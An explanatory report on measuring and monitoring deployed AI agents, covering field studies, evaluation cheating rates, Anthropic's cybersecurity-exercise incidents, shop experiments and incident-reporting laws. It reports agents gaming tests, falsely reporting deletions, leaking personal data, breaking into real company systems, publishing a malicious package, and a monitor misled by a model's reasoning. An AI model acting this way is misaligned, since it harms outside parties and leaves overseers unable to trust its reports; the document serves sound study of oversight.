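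Cheating rates range from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's other models also differ, with Gemini 4 Neon cheating in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Frequent cheating is therefore not inevitable in capable agents.

However, an average over scenarios can be hard to interpret. An agent that cheated in one of every 25 runs of each scenario would score 4%, and so would an agent that cheated every time in one scenario out of 25 and never in the others. A company whose work resembled that one scenario would need to know which kind of agent it had.

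Deleting the file counted against the agent because the scenario included another team that needed it. If the testers had left that team out, the same deletion would have looked like a good way to free up space.

### What the simulated world doesn't contain

The quiet-room test ends when the correct text is in the correct fields. It can't show whether the hotel's staff read special requests or whether the guest slept well, because the simulation doesn't include staff or beds. Checking the whole database can't reveal facts that aren't recorded there, and these databases are small. The invented shop's database, for example, has 86 rows across 22 tables.

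The separate copies that make the test fair also remove competition between runs. Suppose a hotel has one quiet room left and 20 guests' agents ask for it. If each agent works in its own copy of the hotel, all 20 can get the room and pass, although at most one could get it in a real hotel.

Starting afresh also means agents never have to deal with their earlier mistakes. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Gupta (2026) tested ten coding agents on 280 chains of 20 requests, where each request built on the code from the previous ones. The agents completed 95% of requests given individually but only 51% when the requests came in chains.

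Agents declared a request done once their own tests passed. If those tests missed a mistake, it stayed in the code, and the next request failed about twice as often. Agents were also poor at finding such mistakes by reading the code. When Gupta asked them whether an implementation was correct, they were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

When an agent failed a request, Gupta told it that the result was wrong and gave it one chance to repair the code. This raised completion in chains from 51% to 59%, and repaired mistakes no longer affected later requests.

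A chain of requests lets testers observe harm that appears later, as long as it appears in the code. Testers could extend other tests similarly, for example by giving several agents the same hotel database or by adding records for other guests. They could also make the simulated people more difficult. ThinkingBox's customers are cooperative and never change their minds, and no strangers interrupt the conversation, although some did in Shapira and colleagues' study.

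Each addition lets the test cover more of the world, but someone has to think of it first. Some facts don't exist until people start using the agent. If guests learn that the hotel's agent approves every request for a quiet room, more will ask, and the hotel will run out of quiet rooms sooner. People's requirements can change too. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a manager who doesn't realise that large refunds need human approval until an agent has processed its first four-figure refund.

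## Field studies and incident reports of agents among people and live systems

In a field study, researchers can start an agent first and work out afterwards which facts mattered. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues did this with six agents that used email and chat.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging channels, memory and tools. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and shared one server on the chat service Discord. Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. Each agent had its own virtual machine, where it could rewrite its own instructions.

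An agent's *owner* was the person who had set it up and could change or withdraw its permissions. Anyone else who talked to it was a *non-owner*. The twenty researchers spent their two weeks trying to make the agents fail, and the study describes eleven cases. In one, an agent mistook a non-owner for its owner and deleted its own memory and instructions. In another, an agent removed people from the chat server because it was following a rulebook that an outsider could edit. In a mostly positive case, Doug taught Mira how to download research papers.

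Five further cases describe attempts that the agents resisted. Jarvis, for example, refused to alter stored emails directly. The 11 failures in 16 cases do not mean that agents fail 69% of the time, because the researchers chose which cases to describe, left out some unsuccessful attempts, and often kept trying until something worked. Several of them failed to pass as an agent's owner before one succeeded. Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to show that serious weaknesses exist, which takes only one example, and did not try to estimate how often the failures occur.

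People also prompted most of what the agents did, partly because the software for scheduled tasks kept breaking. The study is therefore better evidence about agents among people than about agents left alone.

### An email that survived its deletion

Natalie, a non-owner, emailed Ash a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret. Ash then revealed that there was a secret, though not what it was, and Natalie asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting an email. It eventually suggested resetting its whole email setup, asked Natalie to confirm, and went ahead. It then reported that the reset was complete and the secret was gone.

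Ash's owner, Chris, checked the mailbox on Proton's website, and the message was still there. Ash had wiped only the mail setup on its own machine.

| Fact | Ash's account | Actual state |
|---|---|---|
| The email | Deleted | Still on Proton's server |
| The mail setup on Ash's machine | Reset | Unusable until Chris reinstalled it by hand |
| The existence of a secret | To be handled "silently via email only" | Mentioned in a public chat channel |

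Everyone involved had a different boundary for the system. Ash treated its own machine as the whole system. Natalie's request covered every copy of the email, wherever it was. Chris needed a working mail setup, which the request didn't mention. Other people had written to that address, and nobody had consulted them. Asking Ulrich's boundary questions would have brought this up.

If "deleted" means that no copy survives anywhere, the copy on Proton's server was an unobserved variable. Ash could have used its mail program to look for that copy before the reset, which removed the program. If "deleted" means only that Ash's machine holds no copy, the report was correct and the surviving email was outside the boundary. Chris's loss was an omitted variable in either case, because a score for keeping the secret doesn't depend on whether the mail still works.

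The researchers caught the false report because Chris checked whether it was true. A state-based test would have caught it only if the state it measured had included Proton's server.

### One deletion, two verdicts

The next day, Chris asked Ash to summarise what had happened and post about it. Ash published an account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that presented the reset as a success. The day after that, acquaintances told the researchers that another agent had put Ash on its "arrests" list. That agent accused Ash of credential theft, alleging that Ash had "accessed and deleted confidential information (Natalie's password) without authorization".

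The same reset counted as protecting a secret in one account and stealing it in the other. Both accounts relied on the false report that the email was gone. Correcting that report would remove the word "deleted" from the charge, but it wouldn't settle whether Ash had permission. That depends on whose permission should count. Natalie, whose secret it was, had asked for the deletion and approved the reset, but Ash's owner, Chris, knew nothing about it.

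The other agent's post has since disappeared, so it is hard to tell how that agent reached its verdict. A disagreement between Doug and Mira, who had the same owner, Andy, and used the same model, is better documented. When Natalie separately asked each to move a file, Doug refused and Mira agreed.

Andy later reminded both agents to check their email, and they posted summaries of their work in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and warned that the request was unreasonable. Mira replied that it had given more weight to the fact that Natalie was a researcher, and asked Andy which agent was right. Mira then adopted Doug's stricter policy without further human intervention.

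Shapira and colleagues see this as a promising way for agents to warn one another. But a monitor that measured agreement between the agents would have recorded an improvement even if Doug had been wrong. Moving the file did no reported harm.

Another case shows why agreement between agents can be poor evidence. Two agents, Doug and Mira, each received an email saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. They asked Andy's Discord account and treated its reply that it was still Andy as proof, but an impostor would have given the same reply. The agents were right that nobody had taken over the account, but their check could not have shown this. Their agreement added no evidence because both relied on the same reply.

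### Personal data inside a forwarded email

The agent Jarvis managed a mailbox for an invented owner. The researchers had planted an email there containing a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details. Jarvis refused when a non-owner asked for the Social Security number, but it forwarded the whole email, including the number, when asked to.

Suppose a company measures privacy by the share of requests for sensitive data that its agent refuses. Jarvis would score 100% on this exchange, because only the first request mentioned sensitive data and Jarvis refused it. But the sensitive number still reached someone who had no right to it. A better measure would track where the data goes, which requires knowing what each outgoing message contains and whether the recipient may have it.

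Jarvis could read the email, so the first of these facts was available, but the second is harder to establish. Shapira and colleagues argue that current agents lack a *stakeholder model*, a reliable representation of whom they serve, whom they are dealing with and who else might be affected. An agent's instructions may name its owner, but the agent often cannot reliably check that the person writing to it is that owner.

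Even the owner's permission might not be enough, because a privacy score based only on the owner's consent would not cover the people who write to the owner. Jarvis also disclosed a personal secret of Natalie's from an email in the same mailbox.

In a related case, Ash had published the names of six researchers without asking them, and one objected. Ash removed the names from its memory files and said that the record was gone. But the names were still in the conversation it was working from, and another researcher noticed that Ash still knew one of them. The email reset had similarly cleared Ash's machine while the information survived elsewhere.

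### Processes that kept running and replies that stopped

Some tasks changed the owner's machine in ways nobody had requested. When a non-owner asked Ash to watch a file, Ash started two background programs. It then reported "Setup Complete!", which was accurate about the setup but left out that the programs would run until somebody stopped them. In another test, Ash and Flux answered each other's messages for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text that a language model processes.

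The researchers had designed that test after an accident in which the agents' owner misread the state. The agents seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange, so the owner panicked and shut Flux down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting them every few messages.

Quinn's replies on some politically sensitive subjects, such as the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, broke off with "An unknown error occurred". Shapira and colleagues attribute these failures to Moonshot AI, the provider that hosts the model. To Quinn's owner, a blocked reply looks much like a technical fault, so a count of errors would include both. Perhaps only the provider's servers record which one occurred.

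### Four exercises that reached real systems

In those cases, people knew the agents were dealing with a live chat server and real email. In incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, the testers were wrong about where the test environment ended and live systems began. Anthropic's Claude models were doing security exercises that required them to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise.

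Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents on September 9. They involved seven runs, each of which lasted between about 10 and 34 hours:

| Model | How it treated the outside systems | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | As part of a simulated internet | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed |
| An internal research model | As part of a sealed copy of the internet | Broke into an outside system, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
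| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | As real, but part of the exercise | Downloaded a company's user data and, in one run, deleted an account |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | As part of the exercise | Broke into an outside system after failing to abort the task |

In the second row, the research model was wrong about whether the systems were real. In the third, Opus 4.7 got that right but wrongly assumed that a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target had agreed to take part.

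The difference affects which correction works. Anthropic replayed Opus 4.7's run from points before it acted, with small changes to its input. Without changes, it acted against the company in about 69% of replays. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years left the rate at about 67%. A notice on the company's system that access wasn't permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, and most of those cases were harmless reading. A firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. More evidence that the company was real didn't help because Opus 4.7 had treated the company as real throughout.

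Mythos 5 is a harder case. At one decision point, it said the system might be real in about 11% of replays, and stronger evidence that the system was real raised that to about 88%. But it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the stronger evidence. Telling it explicitly that the system was live on the public internet did stop it from publishing the package there, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

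### What the company concluded about the models' conduct

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because two of the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic thought it had been too quick to infer what the models believed from what they wrote. It judged their conduct misaligned, citing reasoning biased towards whatever let the model continue, and recklessness in pursuing the task. It found no attempt to hide anything, no coordination with other agents and no aim beyond the exercise.

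The evidence of bias includes a comparison with fresh copies of Mythos 5. Each copy saw a single result from the run, without the others, and had to say whether it came from a real system. The copies said "real" for 79% of the results, whereas the original model had clearly done so for about 1%. Part of this gap arises because the copies had to answer the question, while the original model didn't address it for 27% of the results. But the original model described 72% of the results as simulated, so the requirement to answer can't explain most of the difference.

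The models' explanations could also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about half when researchers removed the reasoning. With the reasoning included, the monitor in effect used the model's boundary, which placed the actions inside a simulation, where they looked acceptable.

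However, hiding the reasoning isn't a general solution. In the research model's run, the monitor flagged nothing in the actions or their results, and it caught the incident only because the model eventually wrote that it had harmed a real company.

Anyone who graded only whether the model found the hidden text would not have counted the harm. The affected organisations weren't necessarily recording it either. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic made contact with two of the three organisations in the July report, and neither had detected the activity. The public repository, however, removed the malicious package within an hour.

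Anthropic was judging its own models, and it acknowledges that small changes in wording altered the models' answers to its questions. It has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to the transcripts and its staff for a separate investigation.

### A shop that made money

Commercial deployments are easier to score because shops already track their money. Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes its original instructions, which included generating profits and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

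The agent Claudius lost money at first when it ran a business. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. The business improved, and loss-making weeks became rare.

The profit figure couldn't show that Claudius and Cash were ready to sign an illegal contract. An employee had proposed fixing a price for onions to be bought in January, and the agents saw no problem until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered an employee $10 an hour to work as a security guard, well below California's minimum wage, until somebody pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone. If nobody had intervened, the low wage would have made the shop look slightly more profitable.

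Like profit, the number of discounts could mislead. Anthropic had brought in Cash partly to stop Claudius from giving too many discounts, and discounts fell by about 80%. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled. As an invented example, suppose every item costs $10 and a discount is $2. Going from 100 discounts to 20 would save $160, but going from 10 refunds to 30 would cost $200. The shop would be $40 worse off, but a manager who tracked only discounts would think the change had worked very well.

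Cash also approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. It used the same underlying model as Claudius, and Anthropic thinks the two shared many blind spots. Anthropic suggests that the shop may have started to make money in spite of Cash. Requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer helped more.

### Fair treatment of shop workers

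The employees who used Claudius's shop didn't depend on it for their jobs. Andon Labs later opened a public shop in San Francisco called Andon Market, run by an agent named Luna. Ryan, writing for the trade site RetailWire, reports that Luna had a $100,000 budget, was instructed to make a profit, and watched its human staff through security cameras.

OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, reports that Luna made false statements about what it had done in the store and tried to hire somebody in Afghanistan because of system errors. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so it is weaker evidence than a log or a worker's account. If the summary is accurate, the store could make a good profit in a month when Luna was dishonest with the staff.

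Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers but that Andon Labs formally employs them, with guaranteed pay and legal protections. This is better for the workers, but it makes fair wages at the shop poor evidence of how Luna would treat people if it set the terms alone. Claudius, a different agent, offered $10 an hour when it chose a wage.

### A market where nobody noticed the worse deals

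Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) compared fairness ratings with prices. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents bargained for a week with no human involvement. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

Anthropic ran three other copies of the market for comparison. In two of the four copies, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Nobody knew which model they had.

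For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the mean price was about $20. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Yet people rated the fairness of deals by the two models almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku.

The ratings ran from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other, so 4 meant a fair deal. An average near 4 doesn't show that individual deals were fair, because the average could also be 4 if half the deals cheated the sellers and the other half cheated the buyers. The organisers would also need the spread of the ratings to distinguish these cases.

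A lower price isn't necessarily unfair either. The buyer of the bike had been willing to pay up to $100, and the seller's agent broke no rules by accepting $38. The seller might be troubled that a different agent would have got $27 more, but neither the price nor the transcript of that one sale shows this. Anthropic could see it only because it had run the same market several times.

When people filled in the survey, they could see their results from all four copies, but still not which model had represented them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance could easily produce. People may have cared more about which things they bought than about a few dollars. They were also volunteers trading with colleagues, so the result may not hold where people bargain with strangers for larger sums.

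### Why incident counts don't give rates

Project Deal assigned models at random, so it can estimate the effect of a weaker agent among those volunteers. The incident reports can't support a similar estimate. Seven runs reached outside systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and later about 481 million, so the rate is about one run in 20,000 or one in 69 million, depending on which total is used. Both rates are nearly meaningless, because most of the 481 million transcripts didn't involve a security exercise with an accidental internet connection.

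The rate would be more useful if it covered only runs in which the connection was open and the model had run out of legitimate ways to finish. With, hypothetically, 50 such runs, it would be 14%. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. But in those tests, another program was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and models that concluded they were in a simulation were correct.

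A single report can also make a model look better than it is. The research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, but when Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of replays.

One case is enough to answer some questions. The email on Proton's server shows that an agent's report of a deletion doesn't prove the deletion. But Chris can't learn from it how often Ash's reports are wrong, and would need to know that to decide which reports to check.

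Incident counts also leave out incidents that nobody has noticed. Anthropic's first search, which used AI agents to look through the transcripts, missed a January incident involving Opus 4.6. Staff found it in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

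## Guidance and surveys on monitoring deployed agents

Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts for incidents because it had kept them. Official guidance on what companies should keep and look for is still at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a study of the subject in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) lists what practitioners find difficult about monitoring AI systems after release, but doesn't explain how to do it.

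### Six kinds of monitoring

The study combined a literature review with three workshops in April and May 2025, which had 33, 26 and 157 attendees from federal agencies, companies, universities and civil society. The publication also gives a total of over 250, but these figures add up to 216. The review started with 23 papers and grew to 87. Reviewers then sorted the attendees' statements and excerpts from the papers by topic. The attendees weren't a random sample, so the study shows which problems practitioners recognise, but not how many companies have them.

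Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. The examples in the last column are invented:

| Category | Question | Example for an agent that books medical appointments |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still work as intended? | Share of requests that end in a correct booking |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Minutes when the agent couldn't reach the calendar |
| Human factors | Is it transparent and of high quality? | Whether patients know they are talking to software |
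| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Attempts to get another patient's details |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Whether the clinic deletes call recordings on time |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether people in the area get treatment sooner |

The last category doesn't fit easily within the study's scope. Rao and colleagues cover only the AI system and its "immediate interacting components", and leave out societal indicators and economic trends. That scope includes a clinic's calendar but probably not the health of people who couldn't get through on the phone. One attendee asked which externalities anyone can monitor from the system, and what such monitoring misses.

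Other difficulties arise well inside the boundary. One attendee said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and people who are unsure of this will easily omit an important variable. Other attendees couldn't see what outside applications did with their data. Even within one organisation, an agent's logs may be on many machines, and delays between them can make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same moment. Correct answers to compare the agent's work with often arrive late, cost a lot or don't exist.

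Incident reports can also miss harm that is spread across many people. If a booking agent gave people who write in poor English appointments three days later, on average, than everyone else, no single patient could tell. The study cites research on incident databases that raises the same problem, where harm falls on thousands of people but none of them may be able to observe it individually.

### What developers disclose

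Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each of the 30 agent products in their index, as of 31 December 2025. Some of the counts bear directly on monitoring:

| Finding | Products, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Detailed record of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summary of the reasoning, without a detailed record of tool use | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |
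| No documented default for telling people that they are dealing with AI | 21 |
| Stable public identifiers by which a website can recognise the agent | 7 |
| Browser identification that imitates ordinary human traffic | 6 |
| No published internal safety results | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |

Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety, and 135 of the 240 safety entries for the 30 products were empty. The researchers used only public information and didn't test the products. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies made substantive comments. A company with an empty field may still keep excellent private records, but a customer or regulator can't tell whether it does.

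The identifiers matter to organisations that receive an agent's requests, such as a hospital with an online booking form. ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the index that digitally signed its web requests, which lets the receiving site verify where they came from. Records also tend to be split between companies. For example, a business that builds an agent on HubSpot's platform can't inspect how the underlying model behaves, and HubSpot can't anticipate every way businesses will use the platform.

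A broader survey, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies that build the models on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to the researchers changing the indicators and adding companies, but some companies also stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. How people use the models after release, and with what effects, was among the topics the companies disclosed least about.

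Seven of the indicators deal with monitoring after release: rewards for finding flaws, a process for reporting flaws, legal protection for outside researchers, security incidents, misuse incidents, work with governments, and user feedback. Wan and colleagues also include an indicator for assessing the benefits of deploying a model, but none for assessing the harms. The indicators for security and misuse incidents come closest to covering harms, but neither would cover a booking agent that worked as designed and delayed the wrong patients.

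Researchers can also study the tools developers publish for agents. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined 177,000 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect a model to other software. Tracking published tools can give early warning of new agent capabilities. For example, a tool that let agents use a cryptocurrency wallet appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in January 2025, months before the company behind it announced its agent wallet on its website. Surveys of regulated firms had not yet picked up such wallets. But download counts give only a rough idea of who uses a tool, and a published tool is evidence only of what agents could do.

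### One appointment in the clinic's log

Suppose Amina texts a clinic to ask for an eye scan, which a nearby hospital will carry out. The clinic's log will typically record her message, its AI agent's call to the hospital's booking service, the reply "success", and a new line in the clinic's database. With a good log, the clinic can reconstruct everything its agent sent and received.

The log won't show whether the hospital kept the booking or dropped it in a software update that night. It also won't show that the agent took the last slot of the week and left a patient of another clinic who needed it more to wait, or whether Amina's scan came early enough to save her sight, which her doctors might learn only months later. Staufer and colleagues found that all the companies in their index had limited control over what happens in external tools. Rao and colleagues note that long-term tracking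 may require extra logging and a longer period of observation.

### Reportable incidents in California and New York

Laws on incident reporting also select facts. Officials who receive reports of certain incidents will build up a record of those incidents and no others. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

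- Somebody accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results. (The weights are the numbers that determine how the model works.)
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this don't count.

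A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

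New York's RAISE Act defines a critical safety incident in the same terms. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the original bill with California's text almost word for word, and legislators then negotiated some stronger provisions. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, became law in March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The two laws differ mainly in how they handle reports:

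| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or learning enough for a reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
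| Reports from the public | Officials may review them | Officials may review them |

Most of the harms that matter for fairness or privacy aren't severe enough to meet these definitions. An agent that forwards a Social Security number, offers an unlawfully low wage or underpays a refund doesn't kill or injure anyone. The four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed probably don't qualify either. Based on the facts it disclosed, the damage was far below $1 billion, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything.

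Even a large number of injuries may not be enough. Suppose a clinic's agent fills its slots with new patients, as managers at Bristol Eye Hospital did, and 60 people lose some of their sight while waiting for follow-ups. That exceeds 50 people, but the agent built no weapon, committed no crime and did not evade anyone's control, and 60 separate delays might not be a single incident. A lawyer could argue that the clinic had lost control of the model, but neither law defines "loss of control", and the agent was doing what the clinic had told it to.

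An analysis for the California State Assembly notes that amendments to California's bill narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm. Under the final text, the theft of a model's weights is not a reportable incident of the first kind until someone is hurt as a result.

These limits are reasonable in laws about catastrophes, and the duties in New York's text apply in addition to those under other laws. But an empty register of critical safety incidents would be very weak evidence that agents treat people fairly or keep their data private.

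The deadlines also depend on what developers notice. In New York, the report is due 72 hours after a company has good reason to believe that an incident occurred, so it can't delay by putting off a formal conclusion. Neither deadline starts if the facts are in a clinic's records and nobody tells the developer. The clinic has no duty to report under either law, since it didn't train the model. It could use the public route, but officials, who must review developers' reports, can choose whether to review the clinic's.

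### A monitoring design for a booking agent

Suppose an eye clinic uses an agent to book appointments by phone and text, and rates the agent by the share of slots it fills. The clinic also wants to know whether access is fair, whether patients' data stays private and whether delays are damaging anyone's sight. The steps it could take to find out come from several fields, so evidence for one step isn't evidence that the whole procedure works.

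The clinic first lists the people and organisations that the agent affects. These might include patients who book, patients due for follow-ups, people who hang up before booking, the hospital that does the scans, and the receptionists who correct mistakes. Ulrich and Reynolds' boundary questions help the clinic make this list, especially the one about who speaks for people who are affected but not involved.

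For each value, the clinic then names variables and a threshold, as Noriega and colleagues did for train tickets. It should do this before looking at what its software logs. Attendees at the NIST workshops mentioned the *streetlight effect*, the habit of searching where data is easy to get. A clinic that starts from its logs will probably measure full slots.

Next, the clinic labels each variable by how it knows the value. It records measured variables in every case and checks sampled variables in some cases. It estimates inferred variables from other facts, much as Criado and Such reconstructed unobserved actions from observed ones. Unseen variables stay on the list so that nobody mistakes missing data for good news. One attendee said that recording the uncertainty in monitoring results is extremely important, and complained that people ignore it.

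| Value | Variable | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Fair access | Wait for each booked patient, by urgency and type of appointment | Measured |
| Fair access | Whether the hospital has the scan in its calendar | Sampled |
| Fair access | Number of people who gave up before booking | Inferred from abandoned calls and texts |
| Privacy | What the clinic sent to the text-message company | Measured |
| Privacy | What that company did with it | Unseen |
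| Safety | Sight lost because of a late appointment | Unseen at first, then sampled at later visits |

The clinic should check each result in the system that holds the record. Shapira and colleagues learned that a supposedly deleted email still existed when the agent's owner looked in the mailbox itself. Suppose the booking agent reports 900 bookings in a month, 700 at the clinic and 200 for scans at the hospital. A program can compare all 700 with the clinic's calendar. The clinic can't search the hospital's calendar, so it asks the hospital's staff about 50 randomly chosen scans. If four are missing, the best estimate is that 16 of the 200 are missing, although with such a small sample the true number could plausibly be under 10 or over 30.

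People who never got an appointment won't appear in either calendar, so the clinic needs a complaint route open to outsiders. Ulrich's questions suggest such a route, and both reporting laws provide one for the incidents they cover. Rao and colleagues collected warnings that people tend to ignore automatic surveys unless they are unhappy, and may not report a problem if reporting is a burden or they don't know they can. The clinic could print a phone number on referral letters and have a receptionist fill in the form. The complaints would reveal kinds of failure nobody had listed, but not how common they are.

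Bevan and Hood recommended leaving some uncertainty about exactly what inspectors will measure. An auditor could therefore choose variables each quarter that don't affect the agent's rating, such as the wait for follow-ups. Workshop attendees also raised Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. If the developer starts to reward the agent for short follow-up waits, the auditor will need to add another variable, perhaps the share of follow-up patients whose sight has worsened.

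Some verdicts should be "unknown", like the "undefined" results from Alechina and colleagues' speed camera. Suppose the clinic's standard requires at least 90% of urgent patients to see a doctor within two weeks. Of 100 urgent patients, 80 did and five didn't. The agent sent the other 15 to a second clinic, which hasn't replied. The true share is between 80% and 95%, so the clinic can't say whether it met the standard. The verdict becomes "satisfied" if the second clinic confirms that ten of the 15 saw a doctor in time, or "violated" if it reports that six of them didn't.

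The clinic also decides in advance which events will reopen the list of parties and variables. Dobbe and colleagues would reopen it after dissent, such as a letter objecting that software shouldn't decide who is urgent. California and New York require large developers to describe any criteria that trigger updates to their safety frameworks, and to review the frameworks at least once a year. The clinic's triggers could include a new version of the model, a new tool that lets the agent cancel appointments, and an audited variable that gets worse while the share of full slots rises.

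### What wider monitoring costs

The design requires the clinic to hold more data about more people, including some who never became patients. Removing names doesn't fully protect them. According to a paper that Rao and colleagues cite, an outsider can sometimes identify an agent's user from the times and details of the agent's activities. Keeping less detail is safer, but then the clinic can't compare waits between groups of patients. Checks with the hospital are easier to protect, because the clinic can send a booking reference and get back a yes or no.

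Staff time is the most obvious expense. If each check with the hospital takes six minutes, checking a sample of 50 scans takes five hours a month, and checking all 200 would take 20 hours. Attendees warned that organisations may skip monitoring because of its cost, particularly when agents do long tasks or a person has to review the results. A small clinic might reasonably sample fewer scans and accept a wider margin of error, as long as it reports the margin.

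False alarms use up staff time too. Suppose a program checks 1,000 conversations a month for unsafe advice from the agent, and ten contain some. If the program catches nine of the ten but flags 5% of the harmless conversations, a nurse gets about 59 alerts, of which 50 are false. After a few months, the nurse may start to skim them. A less sensitive program would send fewer alerts but miss more of the unsafe advice. The comparison with the clinic's own calendar should produce far fewer false alarms, so the clinic can run it on every booking.

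Wider records also give more power to whoever holds them. The clinic could use its log to find patients who often miss appointments and offer them worse slots, or to time its receptionists. *How are AI agents used?* notes that the model's supplier may be able to link usage to particular groups of users. Outside researchers need agreements to see such data. Attendees at the NIST workshops observed that some parties have reasons to withhold information that would help society but reflect badly on them. Public reporting doesn't fully solve this, because California and New York exempt reports of critical safety incidents from their public-records laws.

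A patient who says the agent cancelled an appointment would normally have to ask the clinic for evidence against itself. An easy precaution is to text every patient the time, place and reference number whenever the agent makes, moves or cancels a booking. This gives the patient a copy of the record without giving anyone else access to it.
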